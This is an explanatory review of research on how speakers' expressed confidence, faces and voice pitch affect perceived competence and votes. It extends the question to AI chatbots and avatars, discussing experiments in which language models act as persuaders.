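# Persuasive confidence in political candidates and AI systems

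## How a speaker's confidence can change a listener's mind

Persuasive confidence is the influence a speaker gains by sounding sure. Psychologists and political scientists study it in candidates because voters seldom have the time or expertise to check a candidate's claims and often judge the candidate instead. Researchers now run related experiments on AI chatbots, which a campaign can instruct to argue its case.

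Suppose police records show that crime in a city has risen by 10% in four years. At a public meeting, a voter asks a candidate whether crime has gone up, and the candidate answers without hesitation that it has doubled. At home, the voter asks a chatbot the same question and gets the same answer, also stated without any doubt.

The candidate's and the chatbot's answers are equally wrong, and they have about the same expressed confidence, which is how sure a speaker sounds, through words, voice or manner, regardless of what the speaker knows or believes. The two could still differ in perceived competence, which is how able and knowledgeable the listener thinks a speaker is. The voter may have distrusted the candidate's party for years, and may trust the chatbot because it helped with a tax form last week. What the voter ends up believing about crime is separate from both measures, since a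 voter can find a candidate untrustworthy and still come away worried about burglary.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain discuss policy questions by text with a human or an AI persuader. Listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

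### From cue to vote

The usual explanation of why confidence persuades is that a cue, such as a steady voice or an unhedged "it has doubled", leads the listener to judge the speaker competent, and that judgment leads the listener to adopt the speaker's opinion or vote for the speaker. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the mental shortcut of treating confidence as a sign of being right.

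An experiment can show that firm speech makes people seem competent without showing that it changes anyone's mind, so each link needs its own evidence. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* (Linne, Schäfer and Bohner, 2022) examines the link from perceived competence to opinion. Participants read a review of a shower foam, and the researchers varied which social group had supposedly tested it. Participants rated lawyers and career women as more competent than housewives and disabled people (5.6 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). They also rated the foam more highly when lawyers or career women recommended it than when housewives or disabled people did (3.5 against 2.5), although neither lawyers nor career women have any special knowledge of shower foam.

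In a second experiment the team first gave some readers a motive to be accurate and others a motive to feel connected to people. The competent groups kept their advantage with the accuracy-minded readers. With the readers who wanted connection, the pattern reversed, and the groups with a reputation for warmth persuaded more. So a reputation for competence can be worth a lot to one audience and less than nothing to another. (It is not a pure test of competence, since readers also saw the lawyers and career women as colder.)

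A change in someone's opinion may not change their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated. Their own AI persuaders raised more money for charity than professional canvassers, but the sum at stake was a £1 bonus, and the researchers leave open whether the result would hold for voting.

### Two routes to persuasion

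*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) offers the best-known explanation of why a competent-seeming speaker persuades on some occasions and not on others. It depends on "elaboration", which is how carefully listeners think about the information relevant to an issue. Listeners elaborate more when they have the motivation, for example because the issue affects them, and the ability, which includes knowing enough and being able to concentrate. When both are high, listeners weigh the arguments, and any change of mind comes by the "central route". When either is low, they rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise or attractiveness, and any change comes by the "peripheral route". The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most listening falls somewhere between them.

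Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and checks each option against what he remembers. The other hasn't studied and relies on rules of thumb about which letter tends to be right. He may be thinking quite hard, but not about the subject of the exam.

An earlier experiment shows the model at work. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recorded case for making seniors pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The team varied three things independently:

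- **Personal stake.** The exam would arrive either the next year, in time to catch these students, or in ten years.
- **Source.** The report behind the recording came either from a class at a local high school or from a national commission under a Princeton professor.
- **Arguments.** The recording gave eight strong arguments, with statistics and data, or eight weak ones that leaned on quotation and anecdote.

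The same man read every version. For students the exam could affect, the quality of the arguments mattered most, and the source's prestige made no significant difference. Prestige did make a significant difference for students who would have left long before the exam, and argument quality mattered less to them.

As a routine check, the team asked the students to rate how qualified the speaker was on an 11-point scale. The prestigious source raised the rating from 5.7 to 6.8, as intended, but strong arguments raised it more, from 4.9 to 7.6. Perceived competence can therefore be a result of a good message as well as a reason for believing one. This makes it hard to interpret a correlation between finding a speaker competent and agreeing with her.

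The experiment did not vary the speaker's confidence, so its results apply only to expertise and arguments. Under the model, however, confidence can persuade in several ways, because any feature of a message or speaker can act as a cue, serve as an argument, or influence how much and in what direction people think. Most obviously, it can act as a cue, as when a half-attentive voter hears no hesitation and assumes the candidate knows the figures.

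Confidence can also count as an argument. Petty and Cacioppo define an argument as any information that helps a person judge something by the criteria that matter to them. A candidate's calm performance gives relevant information to a voter who wants a leader able to stay calm in a crisis, and the voter may weigh it carefully, but it doesn't help them judge whether crime has doubled.

Confidence may also bias how listeners think about an argument. When an argument is open to interpretation, Linne and colleagues explain, a favourable impression of the speaker can make it look stronger. Confidence may also change how much listeners think. Karmarkar and Tormala (2010), in *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, reported that certainty from a non-expert persuades consumers because it violates their expectations and engages them. That result now looks doubtful, because Løhre, Chandrashekar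 and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated one of the experiments with about a thousand people and did not find the pattern.

This flexibility is useful, but it also weakens the model. If confidence can act as a cue, an argument or a prompt to think, almost any result can be made to fit the theory afterwards. The model can be tested only when researchers say beforehand which role they expect and design an experiment that could prove them wrong, as the 1981 team did by keeping the number of arguments fixed while changing their quality. Petty and Cacioppo also expect opinions that people reach by weighing arguments to last longer, resist counter-arguments better and predict behaviour better than opinions that rest on a cue.

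### How a persuasion experiment works

Hackenburg and colleagues used a design that is now common in research on AI persuasion. Participants first rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned each of them to talk with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about a harmless, non-political topic. Afterwards, all participants rated the policy again.

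Researchers assign people to groups at random because people who choose to talk to a persuader differ from people who don't. They may be more curious, or already half convinced. Random assignment spreads these differences evenly across the groups, apart from chance, so a gap between the groups at the end must come from the conversations. The control group shows how much answers change without persuasion, since people who see a question twice may answer it differently the second time for no particular reason.

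In an invented example, two groups each start with an average agreement of 45. The group that met a persuader ends at 58, and the control group ends at 47. The persuader's group rose by 13 points, but 2 of those would have appeared anyway, so the persuasive effect is 11 percentage points. In practice, researchers fit a statistical model that compares the groups' final ratings while adjusting for each person's starting rating. This adjustment makes the estimate more precise because much of the variation in final opinions comes from differences in starting opinions.

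Champion-level competitive debaters had an effect of 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.8 to 9.7. AI persuaders averaged 13.9 across the first two studies. These figures are average movements along the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. An average of 8.3 could mean that everyone shifted by about 8 points, or that one person in twelve moved from total disagreement to total agreement while the rest didn't move.

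Petty and colleagues at first had no control group in their 1981 exam study. They could tell that strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones, but not whether either had changed students' initial opinions. At the request of the journal's reviewers, they surveyed 18 more students about two years later and checked against older pilot data that campus opinion had not shifted in the meantime. This was a reasonable fix, but a weaker comparison than a control group drawn at random from the same students at the same time.

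Randomly assigning people to a persuader tests the combined effect of the conversation's facts, length, speed and tone. Counting the confident words in the transcripts afterwards does not isolate the effect of tone, because persuaders who write "completely" more often probably differ in other ways too. A cleaner method is to vary confidence and keep everything else the same. Dumitrescu, Gidengil and Stolle (2014), in *Candidate Confidence and Electoral Appeal*, set out to isolate a candidate's nonverbal confidence in this way and to see how it combines with the quality of the arguments. A lack of confidence could reduce support for the candidate even among voters who sympathised with the party, according to the summary in Democratic Audit's *Politicians who do not appear confident as political ‘performers’ are viewed less favourably by voters* (2014). The quality of the speech also mattered,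 and the candidate who combined confidence with a good speech did best.

### Predicting a winner is not explaining the win

In some studies of candidates' appearance, researchers show people photographs of unfamiliar candidates, ask who looks more competent, and then check whether the higher-rated candidates won. If they won more often than expected by chance, the ratings predict election results. But candidates' faces are not randomly assigned, so the prediction alone cannot show that a candidate's face won any votes.

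In *Candidate Faces and Election Outcomes*, Atkinson, Enos and Hill (2009) collected competence ratings for the faces of more than 900 candidates for the US Congress. They found that the party out of power in a district tended to run more competent-looking candidates where the race was closer. Challengers in close races have a better chance of winning whatever they look like, so competent-looking challengers would do better even if voters had never seen their faces. To better estimate the effect of the face itself, the researchers controlled for how competitive the contest was and which party each voter supported.

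Such adjustments can only cover differences that researchers think of and can measure, so an experiment gives better evidence of cause. But election studies, unlike most experiments, use real votes as their outcome.

### What a chatbot is, and how it differs from a candidate

A large language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. The model can then continue almost any text, but it does not yet converse well. Developers improve this through further training, called post-training, in which they give the model examples of good answers and reinforce the kinds of answer that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Much of the model's manner comes from this stage. If raters favour firm answers over hedged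 ones, the model can learn to sound firm even on questions it has little information about.

The other influence on style is the prompt, the written instructions and conversation that the model receives before it replies. A company or campaign that runs a chatbot can add instructions that the user never sees. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade by providing information, and the models wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. But prompts don't fully control a model. When the researchers wanted replies as short as the debaters', some models kept writing too much and others too little, so they had to reset the word target every day to bring the average lengths closer to the debaters'.

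A chatbot's confident tone reflects its training and instructions as well as whatever grounds it has for the claim. Similarly, a candidate who has spent a week rehearsing for a debate sounds confident partly because of the rehearsal. In both cases, listeners can't tell from the tone alone how well calibrated the speaker is, meaning how often the speaker is right when sounding this sure.

The two speakers differ more in the context of the sentence. A candidate usually has a record, perhaps in office, and an opponent eager to correct a false claim that crime doubled. Voters can also see the candidate's face and hear their voice. A chatbot has never held office, faces no opponent in the conversation, and often communicates only in text. Many of the cues that researchers have studied in politicians are therefore absent, so the impression a chatbot makes depends on its wording and content.

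Competence is a large part of what voters judge when they choose a mayor, so a favourable impression of a candidate may be enough to decide their vote. When a chatbot argues about crime or somebody else's candidacy, listeners who find it competent still have to take that as a reason to believe what it says about the subject before they change their opinion.

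## Judging competence from faces and short clips

Voters often see a candidate before they hear any argument, for example on a poster or on a television with the sound down. Psychologists call such a short sample of a person's appearance or behaviour a thin slice. People who know nothing else about two candidates can pick the winner from thin slices more often than they would by chance. It is harder to tell whether the candidate's appearance contributed to the win.

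### A glance at two photographs

Todorov and colleagues (2005), in *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, showed people black-and-white headshots of the winner and runner-up in a US Senate or House race and asked which person looked more competent. If a participant recognised either face, the researchers discarded the answer. The candidate whom most participants thought more competent won 71.6% of 95 Senate races and 66.8% of 600 House races. In 2004, when the team collected the ratings before polling day, the candidate rated more competent won 22 of 32 Senate races (68.8%), compared with an average of 16 expected by chance.

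These participants could look for as long as they liked. In a separate experiment, 40 people saw each pair for one second and took about one more second to answer. Their judgments matched the results of 67.6% of the Senate races.

Across the 95 Senate races, candidates' competence ratings also correlated with the margin of victory at 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The ratings therefore accounted for about 19% of the variation in the margin (0.44 squared).

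To check whether participants were simply picking the face they liked, the researchers asked for judgments of seven traits. Ratings of competence, intelligence and leadership tended to go together, and their average correlated at 0.58 with the gap in votes. Ratings of honesty, trustworthiness, charisma and likability did not predict the gap. Competence ratings still predicted it after the researchers controlled for how old, attractive and familiar the faces seemed.

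Candidates who look competent are not necessarily competent. Todorov and colleagues knew of no good evidence that people can read character accurately from a face. They mention Charles Darwin, who nearly missed his voyage on the *Beagle* because the captain took his nose as a sign that he lacked energy.

Ballew and Todorov (2007), in *Predicting political elections from rapid and unreflective face judgments*, had people judge competence from the faces of candidates in 89 races for state governor, with glances as short as a tenth of a second. The candidate most people judged more competent won 59.6% of the races after a tenth of a second, 68.5% after a quarter of a second and 62.9% with no time limit. The differences between these figures could easily be due to chance. The 59.6% alone is not convincingly better than chance, although the same quick judgments did correlate with the candidates'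 vote shares (r = 0.21). Pooling all three conditions gave 64.0%, which is clearly better than chance.

In a second experiment, the researchers told some participants to think carefully and make a good judgment. These participants took much longer and picked fewer winners than people who saw the faces for a quarter of a second or had to answer within two seconds. Ballew and Todorov suggest that deliberation only added noise to their first impression. This need not conflict with the elaboration likelihood model, in which careful thought makes people less dependent on superficial cues, because these participants had only a face to judge and no arguments to weigh.

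### Ten seconds of a silent debate

A candidate with more money can hire a better photographer, which weakens photographs as evidence. Benjamin and Shapiro (2009) avoided this problem in *Thin-Slice Forecasts of Gubernatorial Elections* by using clips of both candidates from the same televised debate, filmed with the same lights and cameras.

They took recordings of debates from 58 elections for governor between 1988 and 2002, cut random ten-second clips in which the camera showed only one candidate, and dropped any clip that gave away a name or a party. They showed 264 students, nearly all from Harvard, 21 pairs of clips each, most of them silent. After each clip, the students rated how attractive, likable and conservative the candidate seemed, and how good a leader. After each pair, they guessed which candidate was the Democrat and which had won, and could earn an extra dollar on each question.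 The researchers left out any election in which a student recognised a candidate.

An average of 58% of the students picked the winner after watching the clips without sound. The share of students who expected the Democrat to win explained about 22% of the variation in the two parties' vote shares. Growth in state income, a standard variable in election forecasts, explained less than 6%. Incumbency explained slightly more than the students' predictions did, and campaign spending explained more still. Adding the students' predictions to a forecast that already included incumbency, spending and the state's voting history increased the explained variation by only about two percentage points.

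It is unclear what the students were responding to. They couldn't tell which candidate was the Democrat (53% identified the Democrat, which is no better than guessing). Their ratings of attractiveness, likability and leadership explained only about a third of their success.

Benjamin and Shapiro also tested whether the students had noticed which candidate expected to win. Ten research assistants, who did not know the results, rated how confident each candidate looked. Their ratings agreed fairly well, so they probably reflected real differences between the candidates. But apparent confidence did not correlate with the candidates' vote share or with the students' guesses. In the experiment by Dumitrescu and colleagues, however, a candidate who visibly lacked confidence could lose support. The two results are compatible if an obvious lack of confidence hurts a candidate but the smaller differences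 between two practised debaters have little effect.

For 33 of the elections, the researchers compared three versions of the clips. With no sound, 57% of viewers picked the winner. The same share did with muffled sound, which let them hear the tone of voice but not the words. With full sound, 53% did. The drop is too small to be reliable across so few elections, but there was no sign of a gain. Hearing the words did help viewers identify the Democrat, but it also made them much more confident that they had picked the winner, so their calibration got worse.

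The students were making forecasts, and the researchers did not measure whether a clip changed anyone's opinion of a policy, so this result doesn't show that pictures persuade people better than words do. Testing that would take a persuasion experiment with the same message in both formats.

### What 58% means

If one of these viewers guessed the results of 100 races, she would get 58 right on average, compared with 50 for someone tossing a coin. Her score alone would be weak evidence of skill, because about one in 15 people tossing a coin would also get 58 or more right. Benjamin and Shapiro could rule out chance only because they averaged the guesses of many viewers over many elections.

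This 58% is how often an average viewer was right, while the 68.8% for Senate photographs is how often the majority was right, so the two figures don't show that a still picture is more informative than a video. Ballew and Todorov collected judgments on the 2006 Senate races two weeks before the vote and report both measures. The average participant chose the eventual winner 55% of the time, while the majority chose the winner in 72.4% of the races. Pooling judgments helps because individual people's odd reactions to a face cancel each other out.

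Pooling these judgments can improve accuracy only to a limited extent. In Ballew and Todorov's first experiment, 120 people chose the candidate whose face looked more competent, and each person's choices matched the winner about 57% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right in more than nine races out of ten. The majority was right in only 64.0% of races, so the participants must have shared many of their errors.

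### Does the face win the votes?

Atkinson and colleagues estimated that a Senate challenger's face shifted the vote by about 4 points among independents and 1 to 3 points among partisans, after adjusting for the tendency of competent-looking challengers to run in closer races. The challenger's face did not decide the winner in any of the 99 Senate elections they studied. They published a correction to the article in 2010, so these estimates are best treated as approximate.

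These small effects are compatible with people's ability to pick the winner from faces in two races out of three. Appearance can predict winners but change very few results because most races aren't close, and part of the link between appearance and winning comes from who chooses to run where.

Benjamin and Shapiro checked for the same problem in their own data. If parties saved their most appealing candidates for promising states, the students' guesses should also have correlated with the previous election's results there or with local economic conditions, but they did not. This makes selection a less likely explanation, though parties may know things about a race that do not appear in such figures.

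*Predicting Elections* (Antonakis and Dalgas, 2009) used photographs of 57 pairs of opponents from an old French parliamentary election. According to Scientific American's *The body politic*, Swiss children aged 5 to 13 played a computer game based on Odysseus's voyage from Troy to Ithaca, then chose which of two faces they wanted as captain of their ship. They tended to choose the candidate who had won, as did Swiss adults who judged competence from the same pairs. The study is sometimes taken as evidence that voters are shallow.

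The children had no political knowledge, so the impression must be available to anyone who looks. But the result doesn't show whether candidates' faces influenced voters. If French parties had put their most captain-like candidates in winnable seats, the children would have picked the winners just as often, even if no French voter had cared about faces.

The most direct evidence that appearance can change a voter's choice comes from two experiments in *Face Value?* (Ahler and colleagues, 2017), conducted just before real primary and general elections. The researchers randomly gave some voters ballots with photographs of the candidates and others ballots without them. Both groups chose among the same candidates, with the same parties, money and chances of winning. The photographs increased the vote for better-looking candidates.

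It is less clear how often that happens in an ordinary election. Ballots for the US Congress don't normally carry photographs, so a candidate's face can affect a vote only if the voter has seen it elsewhere and is still influenced by it when voting.

### What else the voter knows

If voters use a face as a substitute for information, it should matter most to those who know little else about the candidates. Todorov and colleagues found signs of this when they asked people to cast imaginary votes from photographs alone. Those votes had a correlation of 0.83 with the competence ratings, compared with 0.56 for real results in the same kind of race. Real voters had also heard about parties, records and policies, which presumably weakened the effect of the first impression.

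The ballot experiments had similar results. In general elections, the photographs influenced voters who knew little about politics but did not seem to affect knowledgeable voters. In primaries, they influenced even knowledgeable voters and strong partisans, likely because the candidates belong to the same party and voters can't use party affiliation, the most useful shortcut, to choose between them.

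In *Looking the Part*, Lenz and Lawson (2011) asked whether the effect of candidates' looks on poorly informed voters depends on television, since voters can't be swayed by a face they haven't seen. They combined the competence ratings that Ballew and Todorov had collected before the 2006 elections with a large survey of American voters. The survey recorded how people meant to vote, how much television they watched and how many factual questions about politics they could answer.

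Among the least informed quarter of voters, candidates' looks were more strongly linked to votes for those who watched more television. In races for governor, when 10 percentage points more raters thought a candidate looked more competent than the opponent, the candidate's vote share was 1.1 points higher among these voters if they watched little television and 3.2 points higher if they watched a lot. In Senate races, the figures were 4 and 5.5 points. Television made no consistent difference for better-informed voters.

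Parties choosing good-looking candidates for winnable seats does not easily explain this pattern, because that should affect heavy and light viewers alike. But Lenz and Lawson did not assign anyone to watch television, and *Do campaign posters trigger voting based on looks?* (Herrmann and Shikano, 2020) points out that broadcasters may give good-looking politicians more airtime or kinder coverage. Research on Israel's parliament and the US Congress has found that attractive members appear on television more. Poorly informed viewers might then be responding to what they heard about a candidate, and the bias would be the broadcaster's.

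Herrmann and Shikano tried to separate these explanations in Germany, where posters of local candidates line the streets before an election and usually show little more than a face, a name and a party. They had American raters judge about 1,000 candidates from the 2009 federal election. The most attractive candidates gained about 1.2 percentage points over the least attractive. The advantage seemed to come from candidates whom voters remembered seeing on posters, but the evidence was not strong enough to rule out chance. They found no conclusive effect of looking competent.

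The last result raises doubt about which trait matters. In the American Senate data, competence mattered and attractiveness didn't. The German pattern was closer to the reverse. PsyPost's *Study suggests that attractive candidates for the U.S. House of Representatives* reports an American study that also linked electoral success to physical attractiveness. Yet in *Predicting Election Outcomes from Positive and Negative Trait Assessments of Candidate Images* (Mattes and colleagues, 2010), attractive candidates were more likely to lose, mainly because some looked both attractive and incompetent. Candidates who looked more physically threatening than their opponents lost 65% of the races.

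Some of this confusion probably comes from the ratings themselves. People tend to see attractive individuals as warmer and more competent, according to a meta-analysis of 65 studies described in Mays Business School's *‘Beauty bias’ strongly shapes who we view as leaders*. A rater asked about competence may therefore partly be judging attractiveness, and vice versa. The safest reading is that some favourable impression from the face is linked to votes in many places, and that in some of them competence best describes that impression.

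Researchers disagree about whether competence judgments from faces predict elections in South Korea. *Competence Judgments Based on Facial Appearance Are Better Predictors of American Elections* (2015) compared Korean and American raters and found that perceived competence predicted American results far better than Korean ones. In imaginary elections, though, both groups voted for the face that looked more competent. The researchers concluded that Koreans form the same impressions but rely on them only when they have no other information.

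Lin, Adolphs and Alvarez (2017), in *Cultural effects on the association between election outcomes and face-based trait inferences*, found a flaw in that comparison. All the Korean participants had rated the American candidates first, so tiredness or practice could have affected their ratings of the Korean ones. Lin and colleagues varied the order and showed the same 45 Korean pairs, along with 45 American pairs, to 40 white and 40 Korean participants in California. The average participant's choice matched the result in 54.6% of the American races and 54.2% of the Korean ones, both only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. This design is better, but its Korean participants lived in the United States, so the study can't show how voters in South Korea would respond.

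People of higher socio-economic status also use a competent face as a shortcut. In experiments from 2025 that PsyPost describes, participants generally preferred competent-looking politicians, and those of higher status did so more strongly. Status is not the same as political knowledge, though, so a well-paid voter may know nothing about the candidates for county treasurer.

### Faces that a developer can choose

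Unlike a political candidate, the developer of an AI avatar (a computer-generated figure that speaks a chatbot's lines) can choose which face to present, and could test hundreds on raters first. This would increase persuasion only if people saw competence in an artificial face and that impression changed their opinion of what the avatar says.

*Effects of masculinity vs. femininity on competence judgement of politician faces* (2023) provides some evidence on the first of these conditions. Participants rated portraits of unfamiliar politicians and, in another experiment, computerised versions of politicians' faces. The computerised faces received lower ratings overall, perhaps because they looked less natural and lacked the formal suits of the portraits. Participants still rated the winners as more competent than the runners-up with these faces, but the gap was smaller than for the portraits.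 This suggests that clothes, hair and other details, all of which a developer could also control, had contributed to the impression.

But the participants only rated copies of real politicians' faces. They did not hear an avatar argue for a policy, and the researchers did not measure changes of opinion, so the experiment did not test the second condition. There is evidence that a reputation for competence can persuade, such as the shower-foam experiment by Linne and colleagues. This makes an effect plausible but does not show how large it would be for a face on a screen.

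A chatbot doesn't need a face to persuade, since the AI persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used only text. To measure how much an avatar's face adds to or takes away from the effect of the words alone, researchers could give one group written replies, a second group the same replies from a competent-looking avatar, and a third group the same replies from a less competent-looking one. They would need to measure opinions as well as trust, since people might well trust the competent-looking avatar more but agree with it no more than readers agree with the written replies.

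The election research gives some reason to expect an avatar's face to have a modest effect. Faces were most strongly linked to votes when people had no other information, and the link weakened as they learned more. Someone who has talked with an avatar for ten minutes has much more information than a voter who has only seen a poster. The face might matter more at the start, when a person is deciding whether the avatar is worth listening to.

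## Voice pitch and vocal delivery

A voter listening to a debate on the radio forms an impression of the candidates from their voices. According to the review *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence*, researchers have paid particular attention to pitch, or how high or low a voice sounds, among the vocal features that can signal confidence.

Pitch depends mostly on anatomy. When someone speaks, air from the lungs makes the vocal folds in the throat vibrate. Longer, thicker folds vibrate more slowly and produce a lower pitch. Men's vocal folds typically vibrate at 85 to 180 hertz (vibrations per second) and women's at 165 to 255 hertz, according to American Scientist's *How Voice Pitch Influences Our Choice of Leaders* (2016). Most people can change their pitch only slightly, though Margaret Thatcher had vocal training and cultivated a lower voice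 before she became Britain's prime minister.

A low voice is a poor guide to how sure a speaker is, because a man with a deep voice has it whether he is guessing or knows the answer. Listeners may still think it sounds confident. *Perceptions of Competence, Strength, and Age Influence Voters to Select Leaders* (Klofstad, Anderson and Nowicki, 2015) cites research that links higher voices to panic, fear and stress, so a higher pitch might suggest nerves.

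### Changing the pitch but not the words

Real candidates' voices, like their photographs, are hard to compare because the candidates also differ in other ways. The one with the deeper voice may also be older, better known or running in an easier seat. Researchers avoid this problem by making a higher and a lower version of the same recording. A program called Praat cuts the recording into tiny overlapping slices, each centred on one vibration of the vocal folds. It then moves the slices closer together to raise the pitch or further apart to lower it, and repeats or drops some so that the recording stays the same length.

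Klofstad and colleagues raised the average pitch of men's voices from 107 hertz to 127 in one version and lowered it to 91 in another. For women's voices, they raised the average from 199 hertz to 224 and lowered it to 181. The higher and lower versions of the women's voices differ by about as much as middle C on a piano and the A below it.

Both versions have the same speaker, words, accent and pauses. If listeners choose one more often than chance, the pitch must be the reason.

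But the design also gives pitch more influence than it would have in a campaign, since listeners have nothing else to base their choice on. In her doctoral thesis, Tigue (2014) discusses the further concern that listeners who notice what the researchers changed may form a preference they would not otherwise have had. Two experiments she cites reduce this concern. In one, people's preferences among altered faces were similar whether they compared two versions or rated one at a time. In the other, women who heard only one version of each man's voice still found the lower voices more attractive.

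### Pitch and votes in the laboratory

In *Voice pitch influences voting behavior*, Tigue, Borak and colleagues (2012) made higher- and lower-pitched versions of recordings of nine US presidents. They played both versions to 125 people, who voted for the lower voice 67% of the time on average. According to University Affairs' *Low pitched voices get the votes*, listeners also tended to attribute favourable traits to the lower voices when judging attractiveness, leadership potential, honesty, intelligence and dominance. When asked to imagine a country at war, they associated low pitch more strongly with physical prowess than with integrity.

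Presidents' voices are familiar, so the team ran a second experiment with six unknown men speaking a neutral sentence. The 40 participants chose the lower voice 69% of the time. Tigue reports that the preference held even when the two voices belonged to different men.

Klofstad and colleagues tested a larger and more varied group of 803 American adults, aged 18 to 78. They recorded five men and five women saying "I urge you to vote for me this November" and randomly assigned each participant to hear either the men or the women. After hearing a lower- and a higher-pitched version of each recording, participants chose which voice was stronger, more competent and older, and which they would vote for. The table shows how often they chose the lower voice, with a range where the figures for male and female listeners differed.

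| Question | Men's voices | Women's voices |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 72% | 74–78% |
| More competent | 61–62% | 71–76% |
| Older | 77–78% | 83–84% |
| Would vote for | 60–61% | 67–76% |

Perceived age predicted votes less strongly than perceived competence or strength, although the researchers had suspected that a low voice wins votes because it sounds older and therefore more experienced. They estimated that, with the other two impressions held constant, someone who always chose the lower voice as more competent gave it about 31 percentage points more of their votes than someone who never did. The difference was 30 points for strength and 13 for age.

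The experiment gives good evidence that lower pitch makes a speaker seem more competent, but weaker evidence that seeming competent wins votes. The researchers randomly varied the speakers' pitch but not the listeners' impressions of competence, and some listeners might have called a voice competent simply because they liked it. They also did not ask how confident the speakers sounded, so the results concern perceived competence rather than expressed confidence.

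The preference for lower voices varies by audience and contest. In an experiment described in American Scientist, registered Republicans chose lower men's voices 63% of the time and registered Democrats 54%. *Preference for Leaders with Masculine Voices* found that women had no preference between higher and lower men's voices in imaginary elections for a school board and for president of a parent-teacher organisation.

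It is also uncertain whether a lower pitch helps women candidates. In the experiment by Klofstad and colleagues, the preference for lower pitch was strongest for women's voices. When Tigue had 198 people rate unaltered voices, however, a lower pitch predicted more willingness to vote for men but not for women. Unaltered voices differ in many ways at once, which could hide an effect of pitch. The effect may also be too small to matter much once listeners can hear other differences.

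### Pitch in real elections

Klofstad also studied all 435 elections to the US House of Representatives in 2012. Candidates with a lower voice than their opponent were 13% more likely to win and received an average of 4% more of the vote, according to American Scientist. These differences remained after he adjusted for campaign spending, incumbency, the candidate's sex and the political leanings of the district.

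The link between a lower voice and winning depended on the opponent's sex. When two men competed, a voice 40 hertz lower than the opponent's was associated with a 13.9% higher chance of winning. When a man faced a woman, a voice 40 hertz lower was associated with a chance of winning 25.8 percentage points lower. The researchers suggest that a deep-voiced man may seem too aggressive next to a woman, but they had not tested this. Their laboratory experiments could not have revealed the reversal because both voices in each pair came from the same speaker, so no man ever ran against a woman.

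The House results use actual votes, but candidates' voices are not randomly assigned. The researchers say they can't conclude that pitch caused anyone to win or lose.

### Votes are not opinions

Klofstad and Anderson later tested whether a low voice also helps a speaker argue for a policy. They altered recordings of appeals such as "You should support lower taxes" and found that the lower voices were no more persuasive, as Klofstad explains in Science Trends' *Voice Pitch Influences Voters, But Do We Pick Better Leaders*. A deep voice, like a calm manner, may matter to someone choosing a leader, but it isn't a reason to support a policy.

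The two researchers also checked whether deep-voiced politicians are better at the job. They found no relationship between the voice pitch of members of the 2005–2006 Congress and an index of each member's power, which took account of seniority, committee posts and influence on legislation.

### Speed and fluency

Candidates can practise speaking faster or with fewer hesitations more easily than they can change their pitch. Fluent speech also seems closer to expressed confidence than a deep voice does, since people often hesitate when unsure. But the pitch experiments can't show whether speed or fluency makes a speaker seem competent, because the two versions of each recording had the same timing and pauses.

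Researchers could test these features in much the same way. Software can shorten a recording without raising its pitch, and an editor can add or remove an "um". Listeners would need to rate the speaker's competence separately from their agreement with the message, because a fast speaker might seem knowledgeable but be hard to follow.

Tigue examined other qualities of unaltered voices, including how much the pitch wavered from one vibration to the next and how much noise, such as hoarseness, the voice contained. She found no evidence that either predicted people's willingness to vote for the speaker. But a hoarse speaker can be fluent, so this is weak evidence about the effects of hesitation.

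### Phone calls from an AI

Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and his colleagues used AI callers to study whether a speaker's apparent gender affects political persuasion. Dolan (2026) writes in *Researchers used AI phone calls* that even trained actors find it hard to keep gendered habits of speech constant in a live conversation. With a language model, the team could give every caller the same instructions and change only the voice.

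The researchers recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025. Participants first answered three questions about government spending on national defence and three about aid to the poor. The researchers combined the answers into an attitude score for each issue, then randomly assigned each person one of the issues and a caller who sounded like a man or a woman, balancing the groups by gender and party.

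The callers used 14 synthetic voices with various accents, according to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Век. During each two- to three-minute call, the system transcribed the participant's speech, passed it to OpenAI's GPT-4o and read the reply aloud. It asked for the participant's view and then argued for the opposite one. Participants knew beforehand that they would talk with an AI. The researchers measured attitudes again after the call.

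On average, people moved towards the position the caller argued for, and the size of the shift did not differ significantly between male and female voices. Attitudes shifted more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women tended to change their minds more than men. Because gender was not randomly assigned, this last result doesn't show that being a woman makes someone easier to persuade.

One possible exception was that female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes, while male voices had no such disadvantage. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the team's summary, describes these penalties as important. Век, however, reports that the reduction was small and came from an exploratory analysis of particular groups. Comparing many subgroups will sometimes produce a difference by chance, so the result needs a further test.

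This experiment varied the callers' perceived gender, so it doesn't show whether pitch affects persuasion, even though women's voices are usually higher than men's. In the recordings by Klofstad and colleagues, even the lowered women's voices (170 to 190 hertz) were much higher than the raised men's voices (110 to 136 hertz), yet listeners judged the lowered women's voices to be stronger and more competent than the raised women's voices. People seem to judge whether a voice is low for a woman or low for a man, which can't be tested by comparing all the male callers with all the female callers.

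The experiment also provides little evidence about confidence, because the researchers did not make some callers sound sure and others hesitant. To find out whether vocal confidence changes opinions, they would need one synthetic voice to deliver the same arguments steadily to some people and haltingly to others.

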